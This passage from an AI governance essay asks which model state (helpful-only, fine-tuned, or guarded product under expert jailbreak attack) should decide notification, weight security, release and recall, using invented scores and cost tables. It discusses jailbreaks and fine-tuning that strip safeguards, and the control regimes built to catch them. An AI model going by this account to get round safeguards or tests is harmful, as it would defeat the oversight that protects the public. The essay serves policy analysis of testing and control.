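Here, u is the unguarded state and g is the guarded product under attack. A is the most dangerous ability the regulator will let an attacker get from the product, and n is a margin for attacks the testers missed. Better filters can lower s(M, g) but not s(M, u), so they can't remove the duty.

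*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that other safety-critical industries make a similar distinction between inherent risk, before any protection, and residual risk. Many AI companies' frameworks have roughly this structure. According to Bengio and colleagues, they commonly require a capability test before mitigation and, afterwards, an analysis of the remaining risk or a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a given setting. Ziosi and colleagues contrast frameworks in which crossing a threshold mainly means stopping with those in which it triggers specific safeguards. They also find that companies often leave out the safety margin.

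Among laws, the EU's arrangements come closest to this approach. The Code of Practice bases its tiers on capability. Measure 5.1 (in the Future of Life Institute's online edition) requires safeguards that can withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, given how the company will distribute the model. The company proposes its own value of A and must justify it to the AI Office.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, also had two steps. Developers would have compared a model's capabilities with thresholds, then reviewed the result together with their mitigations before releasing the model or using it internally. Like California's law, the bill didn't specify in its list of framework requirements which version to test.

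### Which state for which action

The table matches five actions to states and applies the result to the invented example, with its threshold of 50%.

| Action | State that should count | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Helpful-only, with strong scaffolding and more computing power | 58%, so the developer notifies the regulator |
| Weight security | The same, after fine-tuning on the dangerous task | 66%, so the weights need strong protection |
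| General release of a hosted product | Helpful-only to create the duty; the guarded product under expert attack to decide whether the developer has met it | 58% creates the duty; release depends on whether 30% is acceptable |
| Open-weight release | Safeguards removed, then fine-tuned with the best available methods | 66%, so no release |
| Recall after a jailbreak | The product under that jailbreak, with the tools a likely attacker would have | 30%, so no recall |

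Notification takes little effort and is most useful early. It doesn't interrupt anyone's use of a model, so the test can err towards overstating ability, and a model a few points below the threshold should count too.

Weight security has to allow for fine-tuning, because a thief could fine-tune stolen weights, and it has to start before the final tests. The EU Code requires developers to protect a model throughout its life, until they publish or securely delete the weights, and lets them strengthen that protection in stages as the model becomes more capable. A developer therefore needs an early estimate of the 66%, perhaps from a partly trained version.

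For a hosted product, the score without safeguards is too strict a measure on its own, and a score based on users who don't attack the product is too lenient. The developer should retest the product before giving people a new kind of access. The July FRONTIER Act listed opening a model to fine-tuning and releasing its weights as examples of a "substantial modification" that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. For fine-tuning, testers should try to remove the safeguards through the same service that customers will use.

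An open-weight release needs the most demanding test because nobody can undo it, although a regulator may also ask what the model adds to those people can already download. The July bill was stricter. It excluded harm from information already available in similar form, but only if the source was not a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). Developers could not have used a rival's release to justify their own, so the baseline would not have risen with every launch. The drawback is that regulators would have to ignore free models that nobody can withdraw, even when those models already give attackers the same help.

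For a recall, the test should use the reported jailbreak on tasks hard enough to show what it adds. The result also depends on the attacker's tools. In the example, a new jailbreak that removed every refusal would give someone with basic tools 45%, below the threshold, and a well-equipped attacker 58%, above it. Even then, withdrawal isn't the only option. CNAS lists patching the jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more broadly, limiting access to people with verified identities, and ending public access. A regulator should normally choose the mildest of these that will work in time.

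### What each mistake costs

The reason for using different states is that mistakes have different costs. For any action, a regulator can compare tests by their expected cost:

P(missed danger) × cost of a missed danger + P(false alarm) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a regulator is choosing between two tests of whether a product is dangerous, meaning that attackers can get seriously harmful help from it. The error rates in this example are invented. The unguarded test uses a helpful-only model with strong scaffolding. It misses a danger in 1% of cases and raises a false alarm in 30%, because it ignores safeguards that often work. The product test attacks the guarded version. It raises a false alarm in only 3% of cases but misses a danger in 10%, because testers don't find every jailbreak.

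| Action | Cost of a missed danger | Cost of a false alarm | Expected cost, unguarded test | Expected cost, product test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | $200 million | $1 million | $2.3 million | $20 million |
| Recall | $1 billion | $2 billion | $610 million | $160 million |

The regulator should use the unguarded test for notification and the product test for recall. Each test is as accurate in one row as in the other, and only the consequences of a mistake differ. A needless notification wastes some staff time, while a needless recall takes away a product that many people and businesses rely on.

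The unguarded test reduces missed dangers by 9 percentage points but increases false alarms by 27. It is therefore the better choice when a missed danger is more than three times as harmful as a false alarm. That is true of publishing weights, because a mistaken release is permanent, while a developer can correct a mistaken refusal by publishing later. It is probably also true of weight security, because extra protection costs money and slows researchers down, but nobody can get stolen weights back. Delaying a hosted product is more disruptive than requiring a notification but usually less disruptive than a recall, because customers don't yet depend on the product.

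These figures create a difficulty for the position, because they make the unguarded test the better basis for a recall once a missed danger would cost more than $6 billion. Many cyberattacks would cost less than that, but a pandemic could cost far more. If more expert attacks cut the product test's misses from 10% to 2%, the break-even cost would rise to $54 billion, still well below the cost of a severe pandemic. A regulator who thinks a model could plausibly cause such a pandemic, and doubts that its safeguards will hold, should refuse its release rather than rely on a recall.

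Nobody knows these costs and probabilities precisely. Ziosi and colleagues warn that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions when uncertainty is high and some harms are hard to price. Climate and disaster-risk planners instead test each option against many plausible futures. The choice for notification is robust under this test, since it holds for any missed danger costing more than $3 million, but the choice for recall is much less so.

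Lawmakers can also guard against false alarms by setting a high bar for action. A leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Safety advocates objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Whether a model meets even a high bar depends on its elicitation state, because a helpful-only model might meet it when the product with safeguards doesn't.

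### Making the rule work

A developer with two scores could advertise the 58% to customers who want a capable model and cite the 2% to officials who are worried about it. The law can largely prevent this by specifying in advance which score governs which action and requiring developers to report both together. Developers could still keep the guarded score low by making only a weak attempt to break their own safeguards, so someone else should run or check that test.

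Safeguards can also weaken between tests as attackers learn, so a fixed testing schedule is not enough. If attackers had an independent 5% chance each month of finding a new attack that defeats the safeguards, they would have about a 26% chance of finding at least one in six months (1 − 0.95⁶). The EU Code requires companies to state the foreseeable conditions under which their case for accepting the risk would no longer hold, and to update the case if one of them occurs. A company could name a specific event, such as an outside team finding a universal jailbreak in under 20 hours, so that it and the regulator agree in advance on what reopens the decision.

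Staffing is a harder problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for mandatory testing by CAISI before release. Under the proposal, CAISI couldn't block a model, and developers could release it if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would only be as strong as CAISI's capacity to test models on time. In Europe, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They also wanted it to pay better and hire faster, as the UK institute does.

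More money would help, and a June discussion draft summarised by the Office of Rep. Trahan would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, though Congress would still have to provide the funds. The two-stage rule also saves some work, because models below the threshold don't need the expensive attacks on their safeguards, but it saves little at the frontier, where most models are already above the threshold.

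Agencies can also leave much of the testing to others. According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act both rely on independent verification organisations. These organisations might be lenient with the developers they assess, but the July version of the FRONTIER Act had a sensible safeguard. An organisation could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. The government would then need enough experts to oversee the organisations, which is less work than testing every model twice.

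The most serious objection is that nobody has settled the value of A. Without it, the second stage of the rule provides no way to judge whether safeguards are good enough. Company wording doesn't help much. In the extracts collected by METR, Amazon promises "appropriate safeguards" for a model that crosses a threshold. In an older policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Anthropic admitted that the safeguards required for some abilities were "not clear at present". The July FRONTIER Act would have accepted mitigation that left a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could have passed with weaker protection than a less useful one.

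Other industries have numerical safety limits. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, not the airlines, sets the limit for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing at one per billion flight-hours. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders in September for AI standards that the government sets and enforces. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US proposal modelled on nuclear and biosafety rules, would have agencies publish hazard levels within six months, each with its own required safeguards. That deadline seems optimistic, since companies have struggled to write such standards for themselves.

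Safety cases offer a way to proceed before those standards exist, because the developer has to explain why its safeguards are enough instead of meeting a fixed number. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains that, under established practice, the developer would also document what it had done about each remaining risk, and a named "risk owner" would decide whether to accept what was left. For catastrophic risks, a regulator should make the final decision, since most of the people exposed are outside the company. But a safety case can't rule out dangers that nobody has thought of. Ziosi and colleagues warn that relying on one could create a false sense of safety when risks are numerous or hard to model.

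A regulator could combine safety cases with provisional limits like those in the UK nuclear industry. There, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, operators are usually expected to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable. For the invented model, the regulator might refuse any product that reaches 50% under attack and accept any that stays below 10%. For a product at 30%, the developer would have to show in its safety case that further protection wasn't reasonably practicable. The first limits would be partly guesswork, but regulators could revise them as test results accumulated. According to the Carnegie report, evidence disclosed under California's law is likely to inform later policy in the same way.

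Provisional limits would be particularly useful under the SAFE AI Act. According to Hashim and colleagues, the power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months. Until then, officials could halt a model without a published standard for it to meet. Anthropic faced the same uncertainty in June, when it cut off access to Fable 5 in response to the export order.
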